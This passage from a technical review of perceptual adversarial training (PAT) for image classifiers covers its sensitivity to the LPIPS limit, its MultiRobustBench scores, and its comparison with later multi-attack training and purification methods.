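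Tightening the LPIPS limit from 0.5 to 0.4 cut union accuracy by more than three quarters, mostly because accuracy against warping attacks fell. Adding the projection step had much the same effect, and Laidlaw and colleagues infer that Fast-LPA without it trains at an effectively looser limit. The result therefore depends heavily on a limit that nobody can derive from human vision. None of these tests tracks the loss or the metric during training, so they provide little evidence about whether training is stable.

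In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tracked robustness during three PAT training runs. Average robustness generally rose with more epochs, but robustness to the worst attack fell because of elastic attacks, which warp the picture smoothly. The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally did better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on.

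### Later evaluations

*MultiRobustBench* is also the broadest independent check on PAT. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine attack types, including attacks with an LPIPS limit, at 20 strengths each. A defence's score on an attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack.

In the worst case over all 180 attacks, a variant of PAT with an added regularisation term came first with a score of 3.30, and PAT came second with 3.04. These scores imply accuracies of at most about 3%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The ranking supports PAT's advantage over other defences, but that advantage is almost useless against an attacker who can choose the type and strength of attack.

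PAT came only sixth on average over the attacks, with a score of 58.5, compared with 67.8 for the leader, which trained on three pixel norms at once. An L2-trained classifier scored 65.4, but it used a different network and a million extra synthetic images, so its higher score doesn't necessarily contradict Laidlaw's results. When Dai and colleagues gave PAT the same kind of extra data, its average rose to 69.1. They call this the best result so far, but they used weaker pixel-norm attacks for that test and warn that its scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard. The extra data didn't improve the worst case.

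By late 2025, PAT's average was still competitive for its network size. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an already robust classifier on 21 attack types, including PPGD. The method picks one type per step, favouring those that have recently improved overall robustness. With a ResNet-50, it scored 57.2 on the same benchmark, slightly below PAT's 58.5, but needed about a fifth of the computation. Several of the benchmark's attack types were among the 21, whereas PAT had trained only on LPIPS-limited attacks, so the comparison understates how well PAT generalises to attacks it was not trained on.

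Wang and colleagues report results for PPGD only averaged with results for other attacks, so their paper doesn't show whether accuracy under an LPIPS limit has improved since 2021.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) is more critical of PAT. It presents a purifier, which cleans an image before classification, and reports that PAT protects well only against the attacks it trained on, while purifiers also cope with unseen ones. The first claim is hard to reconcile with PAT's results under warping, where it scored best of all 16 defences in *MultiRobustBench*. The second is hard to check against that benchmark, which excludes defences that use randomness or optimise for each image, as many purifiers do. Gradient attacks can fail on such defences for technical reasons, making them look more robust than they are.
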